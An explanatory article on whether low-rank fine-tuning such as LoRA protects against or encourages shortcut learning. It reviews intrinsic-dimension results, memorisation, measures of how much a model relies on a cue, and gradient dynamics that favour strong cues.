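# Does low-rank fine-tuning make models more or less prone to shortcut learning?

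## Shortcuts, low-rank updates and how reliance is measured

Low-rank fine-tuning is a way to adapt a large pretrained model to a new task that takes relatively little compute. It leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. The correction has low rank, which limits how many independent changes it can make. The most common version is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which a group at Microsoft introduced in 2021. Shortcut learning is a more general problem in machine learning, in which a model learns to rely on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data, and fails when the feature no longer matches the answer. Researchers disagree about whether LoRA's limit stops a model from learning such features or makes it learn them before anything else.

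In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The training data were ordinary except that every positive review contained a stray date, such as 2014-09-25, and no negative review did. They then tested the model on 25,000 other reviews, all containing a date, and it classified 24,488 as positive. A comparison model that had not trained on planted dates classified 10,997 of the same reviews as positive. Half of the test reviews were negative, so the date-trained model misclassified at least 11,988 of those 12,500, and its accuracy cannot have been above about 52%.

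An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem, because reviews from the same source as the training data would also have had dates only in the positive ones, and the model would have scored very well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. The paper narrows the set of possible rules in stages. Only some rules fit the training examples, and those that then fail on new examples of the same kind have merely overfit. Of the rules that remain, only the intended one keeps working when conditions change, and the others are shortcuts.

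Geirhos and colleagues give the toy example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could separate the two classes: shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), and position. The network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects were moved. They add in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors everywhere in an image, could not have taken this shortcut. So a model's form can rule out a shortcut, and the form of a fine-tuning update conceivably could too.

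Shortcuts outside the laboratory are less clear-cut. Image classifiers whose training images showed cows mostly on grass failed to recognise cows at the beach. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but badly on those from new hospitals, because it had learned to identify the hospital and combine that with how common pneumonia was there. One clue to the hospital was a metal token visible on the scan.

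Researchers also use "shortcut" or "spurious cue" for the feature itself, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. Mateos Salles (2026), in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, gives a definition that a computer can check. A feature counts as spurious for a label if the label's conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about it once one knows the feature is present, is far lower than for other features. In the film reviews, a word that is equally common in both classes leaves one bit of uncertainty, and the date leaves none. But a word like "masterpiece" also lowers the entropy, and it is a legitimate reason to predict the label, so a person still has to judge which features ought to matter.

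### What LoRA trains

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input, a long list of numbers, by a matrix of weights W. Pretraining sets those weights using a very large, general body of data. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples for one task. Each step measures the error on a few examples, uses the gradient to determine which way to move each weight to reduce that error, and moves the weights slightly. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The update is the difference between the matrix after fine-tuning and before it, and has as many entries as the matrix itself. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, full fine-tuning therefore requires storing another 350 gigabytes for every task.

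Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze W and trained a compact stand-in for the update. The adapted layer uses

W + (α/r)BA

where A and B are thin matrices, r is the rank and α is a constant that the user sets. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns.

In a layer with a 4096 by 4096 matrix W, the input is a list of 4,096 numbers, which the frozen W turns into an output of 4,096 numbers. With a rank-8 update, A also reduces the input to 8 numbers, each a weighted sum of the original 4,096, and B expands those 8 into another list of 4,096. The layer scales that list by α/r and adds it to W's output. The update depends on the input only through those 8 numbers, so it can respond to at most 8 independent features of the input and change the output in at most 8 independent directions.

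Training changes only A and B. A starts as random numbers and B as zeros, so the product BA is zero and the model is initially identical to the pretrained one. The gradient for A has B as a factor, so it is zero in the first step and only B changes.

W has 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 entries. A and B have 8 × 4096 = 32,768 each, or 65,536 together, which is one for every 256 in W. At rank 2,048, A and B together would have as many entries as W. On GPT-3, whose matrices allow ranks up to 12,288, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried. The size of the whole change also depends on which of the model's many weight matrices the user chooses to adapt. Hu and colleagues adapted only those in the attention layers, the parts that combine information from different places in the text.

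The factor α/r matters for any comparison between ranks. With α fixed at 16, the factor is 2 at rank 8 and 0.25 at rank 64, so raising the rank also scales the update down. Hu and colleagues note that under Adam, the usual optimiser, changing α is roughly equivalent to changing the learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) repeats the advice to set α to 2r, which holds the factor at 2, because a constant α may lead LoRA to low-rank solutions even when r is large.

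LoRA is one of several parameter-efficient methods, which differ mainly in where they put the few weights they train. Adapter layers are small extra layers that run in sequence with the rest of the network. Hu and colleagues found that they added 20 to 30% to GPT-2 medium's running time when it processed short inputs one at a time. Prefix tuning trains artificial vectors placed before the input, which leaves less room for text. BitFit trains only the biases, the constants that layers add to their outputs. LoRA's product BA has the same shape as W, so adding it to W after training lets the model run at its original speed. Dozens of LoRA variants now exist, and He and colleagues sort them by whether they change the rank, the optimisation or the starting values of A and B, or combine LoRA with mixture-of-experts designs, which activate different sets of weights for different inputs.

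### Singular directions

Arguments about rank and shortcuts often depend on which directions an update contains. The singular value decomposition finds these directions, and a two-by-two matrix is enough to show how.

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) maps the input (1, 1) to (3, 3), which points the same way and is three times as long. It leaves the input (1, −1) unchanged. These two inputs give the matrix's singular directions, and the stretching factors 3 and 1 are its singular values. Every other input is a combination of the two, so the directions and factors determine the output for any input. Here each output direction equals its input direction, but in general they differ. A matrix splits into pairs of an input direction, which determines what the matrix responds to, and an output direction, which determines what it produces. Each pair has a singular value, and the rank is the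 number of pairs whose singular value is not zero.

Dropping the weaker pair leaves a rank-1 matrix in which all four entries are 1.5. Each entry is off by 0.5, and the squared errors add up to 1, the square of the dropped singular value. In general, the closest rank-r approximation of a matrix keeps its r largest singular values with their directions, and the squared error is the sum of the squares of the rest. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives this theorem, which goes back to Schmidt in 1907 and to Eckart and Young in 1936.

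A rank-8 LoRA update can differ from a full fine-tuning update truncated to its eight strongest directions. The theorem is about approximating a matrix one already has, whereas LoRA training never has the full update to approximate and only reduces the error on the training examples. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) compared the two procedures on a dataset of online comments. They found that truncating a finished full update lowered the model's reliance on a shortcut, but training with LoRA from the start did not.

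### Measuring reliance

When the experimenter has planted the cue, the simplest measure of reliance is the cue gap, which is accuracy on test examples that carry the cue minus accuracy on the same examples without it. Mateos Salles calls this "accuracy degradation" and places the cue in the test set as it was in training, so that it points to the right answer. A model that ignores the cue should score the same either way.

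The gap is limited by the model's error rate without the cue. A model that is right 95% of the time without the cue can gain at most 5 points from it, however heavily it relies on it. If only positive reviews carry the date and the errors are split evenly between the classes, the most it can gain is 2.5 points. Two hypothetical classifiers show how misleading the gap can be. Suppose each class has its own cue and every test example carries the right one.

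| | Classifier P | Classifier Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the cue | 95% | 80% |
| Accuracy with the cue | 100% | 95% |
| Cue gap | 5 points | 15 points |
| Predictions that flip when the cue points the wrong way | 90% | 20% |

P follows the cue nearly always, while Q mostly follows the text and uses the cue to decide doubtful cases. The cue gap makes Q look three times as dependent on the cue as P, but P's gap is small only because P is also good at the task.

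Real results have the same problem. Mateos Salles planted dates heavily in film reviews and found gaps of about 1 point at every rank on Llama-3-8B, the largest model in that comparison. The gap alone doesn't show whether the model hardly used the dates or got nearly every review right without them.

A gap can grow large when the cue is so dependable in training that the model neglects the task and its accuracy without the cue collapses. Mateos Salles put a coloured patch on every training image of one class in CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and fine-tuned the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The gap was 9.9 or 10.0 points at every LoRA rank from 1 to 64. With patches on five classes, it was 49.9 or 50.0. The two tests behind each gap differ only in the patched classes, which make up a tenth or a half of the images, so every gap was at or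 within 0.1 points of the maximum possible. These results therefore can't show whether rank affects reliance on the cue.

Worst-group accuracy suits data in which the cue arose naturally. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form one group for each combination of label and cue and report the accuracy on the worst group. Their Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of water birds and land birds onto water or land backgrounds, and most backgrounds match the bird. The smallest of the four groups, water birds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A standard image network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The failure barely shows in the average because a group that makes up about 1% of the data can change it by only about one point.

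A low worst-group score does not prove that the cue caused it. The network in that experiment had fitted its training images perfectly, including the rare groups, and 56 examples may be too few to generalise from. The score also depends on which images are in the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that the worst-group accuracy of one earlier method, which was slightly the highest on the original Waterbirds, fell by about 34.7% when the mix of species inside the minority group changed. Sun and Troitskii use a related measure, accuracy on the majority groups minus accuracy on the minority groups, which should be near zero for an unbiased model.

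The most direct measure is the share of predictions that flip when someone inserts a cue that points to the wrong class. Mateos Salles calls this the manipulation success rate. In one set of tests, each class of film review had its own planted word, such as "Einstein" for positive and "Tokyo" for negative, and a language model then paraphrased the training texts in an attempt to remove the words. In eight cases where most of the planted words survived, a small model fine-tuned with LoRA changed between 62.4% and 85.2% of its predictions when the other class's word was added to a clean review. High accuracy does not limit this rate as it limits the cue gap, because correct predictions can flip as well as wrong ones. Any odd word in the middle of a sentence may change a few close predictions, so the rate is most informative when compared with the rate for a neutral word.

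### Reliance, out-of-distribution accuracy and forgetting

Studies of LoRA's robustness often draw conclusions about shortcut reliance from a different measure, out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on the trained task when the test data differ in kind from the training data. The film-review classifier, for example, could be tested on restaurant reviews. It may do badly there because it relies on dates, or because its training data contained no food vocabulary. If the restaurant reviews contain no dates, a classifier whose predictions flip when a date is present may still do fairly well. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by failure on out-of-distribution data, so it is easy to assume that every such failure comes from a shortcut, but many have other causes.

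Forgetting is the loss, during fine-tuning, of abilities the pretrained model had on other tasks. For example, the film-review classifier might no longer be able to translate or write code. He et al. cite several studies in which LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning. This is an advantage, but a model could keep its other abilities and still classify every review by its date.

Shortcut learning can look like forgetting. Sun and Troitskii fine-tuned all the weights of a small language model on film reviews in which a marker appeared in every negative review and no positive one. On a test set balanced so that the marker did not predict the label, accuracy was about 0.51, close to chance, compared with about 0.87 before fine-tuning. The marker caused this drop on the very task the model was trained for, though the model seems to have forgotten how to judge a review. The case also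 shows that a model can learn a shortcut without a low-rank update.

There are three main views on how LoRA's rank limit affects shortcut learning. The first is that it protects against shortcuts, because a small update can hold what the task needs but few incidental cues. This hope draws on evidence that fine-tuning has a low intrinsic dimension (a few free parameters recover most of its performance). The second is that the limit makes shortcuts more likely, because a consistent cue fits into a single direction while a varied task needs many. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) assume this in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* when they look for the unwanted factor in the strongest direction of a LoRA update. The third is that rank alone matters little compared with factors such as the learning rate and the data. This would fit Sun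 and Troitskii's finding that LoRA stayed close to full fine-tuning at every rank they tried, from 16 to 256.

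## The view that small updates keep shortcuts out

Those who think LoRA protects against shortcuts start from the premise that a pretrained model needs only a small change to learn a new task. They also expect a small update to leave more of the model's pretrained features intact.

### How few parameters fine-tuning needs

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, explain intrinsic dimension with a toy problem. A model has 1,000 parameters, and the only requirement is that the first hundred add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on, up to 10 for the tenth hundred. These ten conditions leave 990 directions in which a solution can move without breaking any of them, so the problem's intrinsic dimension is 10.

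Nobody can count the conditions in a real network, so they measured the dimension by experiment. They wrote the network's weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the full list of D starting weights, z is a short list of d numbers, and P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns. P stays fixed, z starts at zero, and training changes only z. All D weights can still move, but only together, along d randomly chosen directions. Li and colleagues repeated the training with larger and larger d until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training. They settled on 90% because the dimension needed for a full match varied too much to be useful.

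Training a network with 199,210 weights to recognise handwritten digits took about 750 dimensions. Across 20 networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, the number of dimensions differed by a factor of only 1.33. When the labels of 50,000 training digits were shuffled, there was no pattern to learn and a network had to memorise each label separately. That took about 190,000 dimensions, or 3.8 per image. Supporters of the protective view rely on this contrast, in which a general rule takes few dimensions to learn and a list of exceptions takes many.

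Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to fine-tuning by using a pretrained model's weights as θ₀. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million weights, needed only 207 trainable numbers to reach 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance on MRPC, a paraphrase-detection task with about 3,700 training pairs of sentences. It needed 774 on a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions. BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, needed 1,608 and 8,030 on the same two tasks.

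Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa and measured six tasks every 10,000 steps. The dimension kept falling during pretraining, even though the pretraining data included none from those tasks. Among existing models, larger ones generally needed fewer dimensions. They compare pretraining to a compression scheme, because the more of language a model's weights already capture, the shorter the description of a new task. The LoRA paper cites both of these papers as inspiration for its idea that the change to the weights has low rank.

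Fine-tuned classifiers also have compact features. *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution* (2025) reports that reducing the features of a fine-tuned BERT from 768 dimensions to 64 random ones lowered accuracy by less than 1%, though this result is about the model's features, not its weights.

### From few parameters to a bound on error

A model with few free parameters has less scope to overfit. Aghajanyan and colleagues derived a bound that holds with high probability and has the form

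error on new data ≤ error on the training data + C√(d/m)

where m is the number of training examples and C is a constant that the theorem leaves open. For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, √(207/3,700) is about 0.24. With all 355 million weights in place of the 207, the same term would be about 310, which guarantees nothing, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. Quadrupling the data halves the term. As they point out, the bound covers only models trained inside the random subspace. Ordinary fine-tuning does not work that way, and neither does LoRA.

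*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (J, 2026) derives bounds for LoRA itself, assuming that the best possible update to a d by d weight matrix has some rank r*. If LoRA's rank r is at least r*, its expected error above the best achievable grows in proportion to rd/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of examples. If r is below r*, LoRA misses part of the target however much data it gets. So the best rank is r*, and higher ranks only add error. With d = 4,096 and 10,000 examples, rd/n is about 3.3 at rank 8 and 26 at rank 64. Only the eightfold ratio between these values is meaningful, because the constants depend on the problem.

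J also reports 168 fine-tunings of two small language models. In all three combinations of model and task, validation loss fell and then rose as the rank increased, and the rise was statistically significant in two of them. But J also proves that a suitable penalty on the update's singular values removes the harm from excess rank, so low rank is one of several ways to restrain the update.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a related guarantee, but it becomes empty at ranks of 32 and above when the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 model is fine-tuned on about 52,000 examples. By the paper's figures, a rank-32 update to one weight matrix has 393,216 trained parameters, more than seven per example. A guarantee based only on counting parameters would become empty at a much lower rank.

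Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, applies the argument about memorising to LoRA fine-tuning on data with some wrong labels. A rank-r update to a d by k matrix has r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom, and Steele proves that the update cannot produce every possible labelling of a training set with more examples than that. An adapter (the trained A and B matrices) with too little capacity to fit every label should therefore fit the pattern that the correct examples share and not the errors. Steele used this idea to build an error detector, which trains a low-rank and a high-rank adapter on the same data and flags the examples that only the high-rank one fits. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the detector's F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, was 91.1%.

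### Memorising the exceptions

Memorising individual examples can help a shortcut survive. In the Waterbirds dataset, a model that classifies birds by their background gets the rare groups, such as waterbirds on land, wrong in training. If the model is large enough, it can memorise those images, reach zero training error and still use the background for everything else. A smaller model lacks the capacity to memorise them, so it has to find features that work in every group.

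In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this by varying model size. They gave rare groups extra weight in training so that every group counted equally. On CelebA, a set of face photographs where the label is blond hair and the cue is gender, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the group it did worst on. Networks wide enough to fit the training data perfectly misclassified more than 60% of theirs. On Waterbirds, they trained a simple classifier on random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained network. Its worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations, and at least 42.4% whenever it fitted the training data perfectly. Larger models had lower average error on both datasets.

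Their simulation helps explain why a large model would rely on the cue. It has 3,000 training points, and the cue agrees with the label in 90% of them. Each point has 100 very noisy measurements of the label and 100 much cleaner measurements of the cue. Averaging the label measurements gives the wrong answer about 16% of the time, so a model that relies on them has to memorise roughly 480 points to reach zero training error. A model that relies on the cue has to memorise only the 300 points where the cue is misleading.

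The best small model in the simulation had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at around 55%. Large models did best when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the cue measurements with noise, and also when the cue agreed with the label only half the time, which would have left 1,500 exceptions to memorise.

They proved a version of this for linear models. When a large model can fit the training data perfectly, training leads to the solution with the smallest weights relative to how clearly it separates the classes, and every memorised point makes the weights larger. This increase grows with the number of exceptions if the model uses the cue, but with the size of the whole training set if it uses the intended feature and that feature is noisy. With a very clean cue and at least 2,000 ordinary examples for every exception, the large model misclassifies at least two thirds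 of its worst group, while a small model can misclassify less than a quarter.

A low-rank update would be analogous to the small model, but the analogy depends on giving rare groups extra weight. Without that weight, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size, since a small model can keep using the cue and get the exceptions wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning gives exceptions no extra weight, and a user who doesn't know about the cue can't add it. Limited capacity also doesn't separate mislabelled examples from correct but unusual ones, so Steele's detector might well flag a water bird on land as a labelling error.

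The data can matter more than the size of the model. When Sagawa and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest, larger models did better on the worst group. On CelebA, a large model trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small model trained on all the data.

Pretraining further weakens the link between model size and shortcut learning. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained models on four datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. Larger models generally did better on the worst group, provided the classes were suitably balanced. But when they sampled the smaller class more often or gave it more weight, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on a set of online comments collapsed during long training, which they attributed to overfitting a few minority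 examples. The memorisation mechanism that Sagawa and colleagues described therefore seems to be real, but larger size alone is not enough to trigger it in pretrained models.

LoRA's limit may also be too loose to prevent memorising. For a single 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8, Steele's formula gives 65,472 degrees of freedom, which is more than the number of examples in many fine-tuning datasets. Steele cautions that the formula only rules out memorising beyond the limit, and does not show that an adapter can memorise everything below it.

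Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the capacity directly by training adapters on sequences of random tokens. These sequences contain no pattern, so an adapter can predict them better than chance only by storing them. A rank-1 adapter on all the linear layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, has about 550,000 trained numbers, and it stored about 1.2 million bits within 16,000 steps. Arbitrary yes-or-no labels for 50,000 examples come to 50,000 bits. Storing labels is a different task from storing tokens, and many fine-tuning runs are shorter, but even at the lowest possible rank the adapter stored about 24 times as many bits as the labels contain.

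Higher-rank adapters do store more, as *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also found. Storage also depends on where the adapter is placed. On the same Qwen model, Tan and colleagues found that an adapter in the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, stored more than four times as much as one of similar size in the attention layers.

### Guarantees for familiar data

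The bounds on error don't rule out shortcuts, because they all concern new examples from the same distribution as the training data, where a shortcut by definition still works. A film-review classifier that relies only on the planted dates satisfies the bound however small √(d/m) becomes. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can even reduce the error on data from the training distribution.

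J's theorem has the same gap. Its target is the update that predicts best on the training distribution, which includes the shortcut cue if the cue helps prediction there. With the right rank, the model would then learn the shortcut from fewer examples.

A low intrinsic dimension may mean either that the task is simple or that the data contain a shortcut. Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, define intrinsic dimension as the smallest dimension at which a random plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. Adding solutions to the set therefore cannot raise the dimension. If a model can fit a dataset either by interpreting the text or by spotting the date, the dimension is no higher than that of the easier method.

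The 90% threshold allows the same confusion. Suppose a cue matches the label in 95% of examples and full fine-tuning reaches 97% accuracy. The threshold is then 87.3%, and a classifier that uses only the cue passes it. Li and Aghajanyan did not measure cues and intended features separately, so their results don't show which of the two a small update can learn.

### How easily models learn cues

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured cues and intended features separately, using description length. For each new batch of examples, a classifier trained on all the earlier batches predicts whether each example contains a given feature. The description length is the sum of its prediction losses in bits, so a feature that the classifier learns quickly has a short description length.

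The first experiment used sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of a 2 as the cue, which required about 400 bits. When the intended rule was the presence of a 1, which required about 300 bits, a small network learned to ignore the cue even though only 0.1% of the training examples contradicted it. When the rule was that the first number equals the last, which required about 398,000 bits, the network kept using the cue even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

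Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 sets of generated English sentences. The shortcut cues were features such as sentence length or verb tense. The easier the intended feature was relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples a model needed before it stopped using the cue. The rank correlation between these two quantities was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the intended feature was easier than the cue, models learned it without any counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown the relationship to be causal.

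This gives the protective view some support, since pretraining can make the intended feature easier to learn than the cue, though it does not always do so. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports results for six sentiment tasks on GPT-2, each with a different pair of cue and intended feature. The cue's description length ranged from 0.19 to 5.64 times that of the intended feature.

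*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses description length to predict which feature a network will learn. In its theory, the network learns the rule with the lowest total of the bits needed to describe the rule and the bits lost to imperfect prediction across all examples. Suppose a cue takes 100 bits to describe and loses 0.5 bits per example, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and loses 0.1. With N examples, the totals are 100 + 0.5N and 1,000 + 0.1N, so the intended rule has the lower total above 2,250 examples. A perfect cue, like the dates in the film reviews, loses nothing per example, so more data of the same kind will never give the intended rule a lower total.

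They tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits with two cues, colour and watermarks. Colour was easy to learn but not fully reliable. Watermarks were more reliable, but a network had to learn many arbitrary patterns to use them. As the training set grew, networks trained from scratch switched from colour to digit shape in one experiment, and from digit shape to watermarks in another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

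If a rank limit acts like a limit on complexity, it should keep a model from learning complicated cues like the watermarks, but not simple ones like the colour. This is an inference, because Marty and colleagues varied the amount of data and not the rank. If it is correct, the protective view would hold only for complicated cues, and most textbook examples of shortcuts are simple.

### Random directions and learned ones

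LoRA also learns which directions to move the weights in, whereas the random-subspace experiments fix the matrix P before training begins. With 207 dimensions out of 355 million, a random subspace captures on average less than a millionth of the squared length of any particular direction in the space of weights. Training therefore can't move the weights straight towards a cue, or towards anything else, and has to use whatever combination of random directions happens to help.

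LoRA trains both A and B, so it can learn which directions to update. In a rank-1 update, A can learn to detect a single feature, such as a date, and B can learn to push the output towards the positive label. Li and colleagues suggested that carefully constructed subspaces might be more likely to contain solutions than random ones. When the training data has a planted cue, those solutions include the shortcut.

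Low intrinsic dimension also does not imply low rank. The weight matrices formed from the entries of Pz generally have full rank, even if z has only 207 entries. Conversely, even a rank-1 LoRA update to one 1,024 by 1,024 matrix in RoBERTa-Large has 2,048 trained numbers, about ten times the 207 that were enough for MRPC. LoRA at ordinary ranks is far from the regime that Aghajanyan and colleagues measured.

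The rank limit may also remove little that training would have used. Balzano and colleagues show that in several kinds of network trained without a rank limit, only a few singular values of the weight update grow large while the rest stay small. They trained these networks from scratch on small images, so fine-tuned language models may behave differently.

Finally, LoRA limits the update but leaves the pretrained model's existing features in place. A large language model is pretrained on text containing many dates and probably has features that respond to them. The update then only has to connect an existing feature to the label, which may take a single direction. Pretraining can make the intended feature just as accessible, and where it does, a small update may be enough to learn the task properly. But limiting the number of directions does not determine whether the update connects the date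 feature or the intended feature to the label.

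## The view that small updates learn the shortcut first

The opposing view starts from the same limit on low-rank updates but concludes that they favor the shortcut. A date planted in film reviews looks much the same in every review, so a model can use it by changing its weights in one direction. To judge the review itself, the model has to recognize praise, complaint, sarcasm and comparisons with other films, and each of these may need its own direction. If an update can include only a few directions, and training selects the most useful ones, the model would learn to use the date but learn little of the task.

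### How a cue gets a strong direction

During training, each input to a layer produces a rank-1 gradient for the layer's weight matrix. The gradient's input direction is the vector the layer received, and its output direction is the change in the layer's output that would reduce the error. A training step adds up many of these gradients, so those that point the same way reinforce each other while unrelated ones stay separate.

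Suppose each of 100 examples contributes one piece for the cue and one for the task, each of strength 1. The cue pieces all share the same directions, so they add up to a single direction of strength 100. The task pieces split evenly among 25 unrelated pairs of directions, so they add up to 25 directions of strength 4 each. The cue's direction is therefore 25 times as strong as any of the task's, even though each example contributed equally to both.

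This argument only works if the task pieces differ in their output directions as well as their input directions. Their output directions don't differ in the final layer of a two-class classifier, where all evidence raises one label's score relative to the other's, so a single direction can hold all of it. The argument therefore applies to the inner layers, which LoRA usually adapts. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues base the theorem behind their cue-removal method on the same contrast.

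### Ten directions competing for room

Suppose the ideal update for a layer has ten singular directions. One encodes the cue and has strength 3, and the other nine encode the task and have strength 1 each. The cue and the task then have the same total squared strength, 9. The best rank-r approximation keeps the r strongest directions, so at rank 1 it keeps all of the cue and none of the task. The table also shows the result for a weaker cue, with strength 0.5.

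| Rank | Task kept, cue strength 3 | Cue's share of squared strength | Task kept, cue strength 0.5 | Cue's share of squared strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 100% | 1/9 | 0% |
| 4 | 1/3 | 75% | 4/9 | 0% |
| 9 | 8/9 | 53% | all | 0% |
| 10 | all | 50% | all | 3% |

The strong cue's share falls as the rank rises, but its absolute strength is 3 at every rank. Whether a higher rank prevents the cue from causing an error therefore depends on how much task evidence the example contains. Suppose a review's date points to the wrong label, and each direction the review activates adds its strength to one label's score. If the review contains all nine kinds of task evidence, the wrong label leads 3 to 0 at rank 1, the labels tie at 3 to 3 at rank 4, and the right label leads 9 to 3 at rank 10. If the review contains only two of the nine kinds, the wrong label still leads 3 to 2 at rank 10.

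The result reverses with the weak cue, which is the weakest of the ten directions and is completely excluded at every rank below 10. The same algebra can therefore support both the protective view and the harmful view, because a low rank favours the strongest directions, and the cue's strength relative to the task's depends on the data and the pretrained model.

### Where training departs from the best approximation

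LoRA trains without access to the ideal update, so it may not find the best approximation to it. Rushka and Klabjan (2026), in *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA*, prove that it does in one case, where training reduces the squared distance between LoRA's update BA and a target matrix, and A starts out aligned with the target's singular directions. Each direction then trains separately, and LoRA ends with the r strongest. They know of no exact solution for LoRA's standard random start.

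They also study a loss that depends only on the sum of a square matrix's diagonal entries, which many different updates can reduce to zero. LoRA can do this even at rank 1, but the directions of its update depend on the random starting values of A. For a 100 by 100 matrix, the rank-1 solution is ten times as large overall as the full fine-tuning solution. So when many updates fit the training data equally well, LoRA doesn't necessarily learn a low-rank approximation of the full update.

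The random start matters from the first step. B begins at zero, and *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) points out that the first useful signal reaches it only through A's random projection of the input. In the worked example, a rank-1 adapter's first change to B weights each direction by its strength and by its chance overlap with A. Averaged over random starts, the cue gets half of the squared strength (9 of every 18 units), the same share as in the full gradient. The first change to A multiplies by the strengths again, which raises the cue's share to 81 of every 90 units. The preference for the strongest direction therefore builds up during training.

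*One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently* (Zhang, Liu and Chen, 2025) proves a related result for LoRA's standard initialization in a linear model. The adapter's output directions stay within those of the first full fine-tuning gradient, and with enough rank its input directions come to align with that gradient too. The theory covers only adapters whose rank is at least that of the target update, so the adapter always has enough rank to learn both the cue and the task. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) describes LoRA as projecting the whole sequence of full gradients through the adapter's subspace. How much of the gradients is kept depends on whether the random initialization happens to preserve their dominant directions.

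LoRA may also learn a strong cue early for a reason unrelated to its rank limit. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reviews a result about networks made of two matrices multiplied together. When the matrices start with small values, gradient descent learns the singular directions one at a time, strongest first, and the time each takes is inversely proportional to its strength. LoRA's BA is also a product of two trained matrices. If the result carries over, the cue of strength 3 takes about a third as long to learn as each task direction, even at rank 10, where the update has room for the cue and all the task directions, so a model stopped early would have learned mostly the cue.

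Full fine-tuning of a single matrix, with the same squared-distance loss, closes the gap at the same relative rate in every direction, so the cue's share would be 50% throughout. But a real network also multiplies many layers together, so full fine-tuning may learn in a similar order. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) describes theory in which a deep network starting from very small weights first learns something that has rank 1 in every layer. Pretrained weights are not very small, so it is unclear how far that theory applies to fine-tuning.

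A cue's gradient fades once the model can use the cue to predict the labels. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong label. At the start of two-class training, that probability is about 50%. If a model classifying reviews learns to use the date and becomes 98% sure of the right label, the probability drops to 2%, and the example's influence shrinks in proportion. This reduction applies to the whole example, so the praise in the review also loses influence. The model may then fail to learn the task directions at any rank, because little gradient is left to push the weights towards them.

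*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defined this effect, which was already known by that name. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that, in a network simple enough to treat as linear in its weights, this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly across examples. In a small demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two curved groups of points. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight boundary could separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this. The paper adds that starvation can help when the dominant feature is the right one, because it stops the network from learning weaker features that would cause overfitting.

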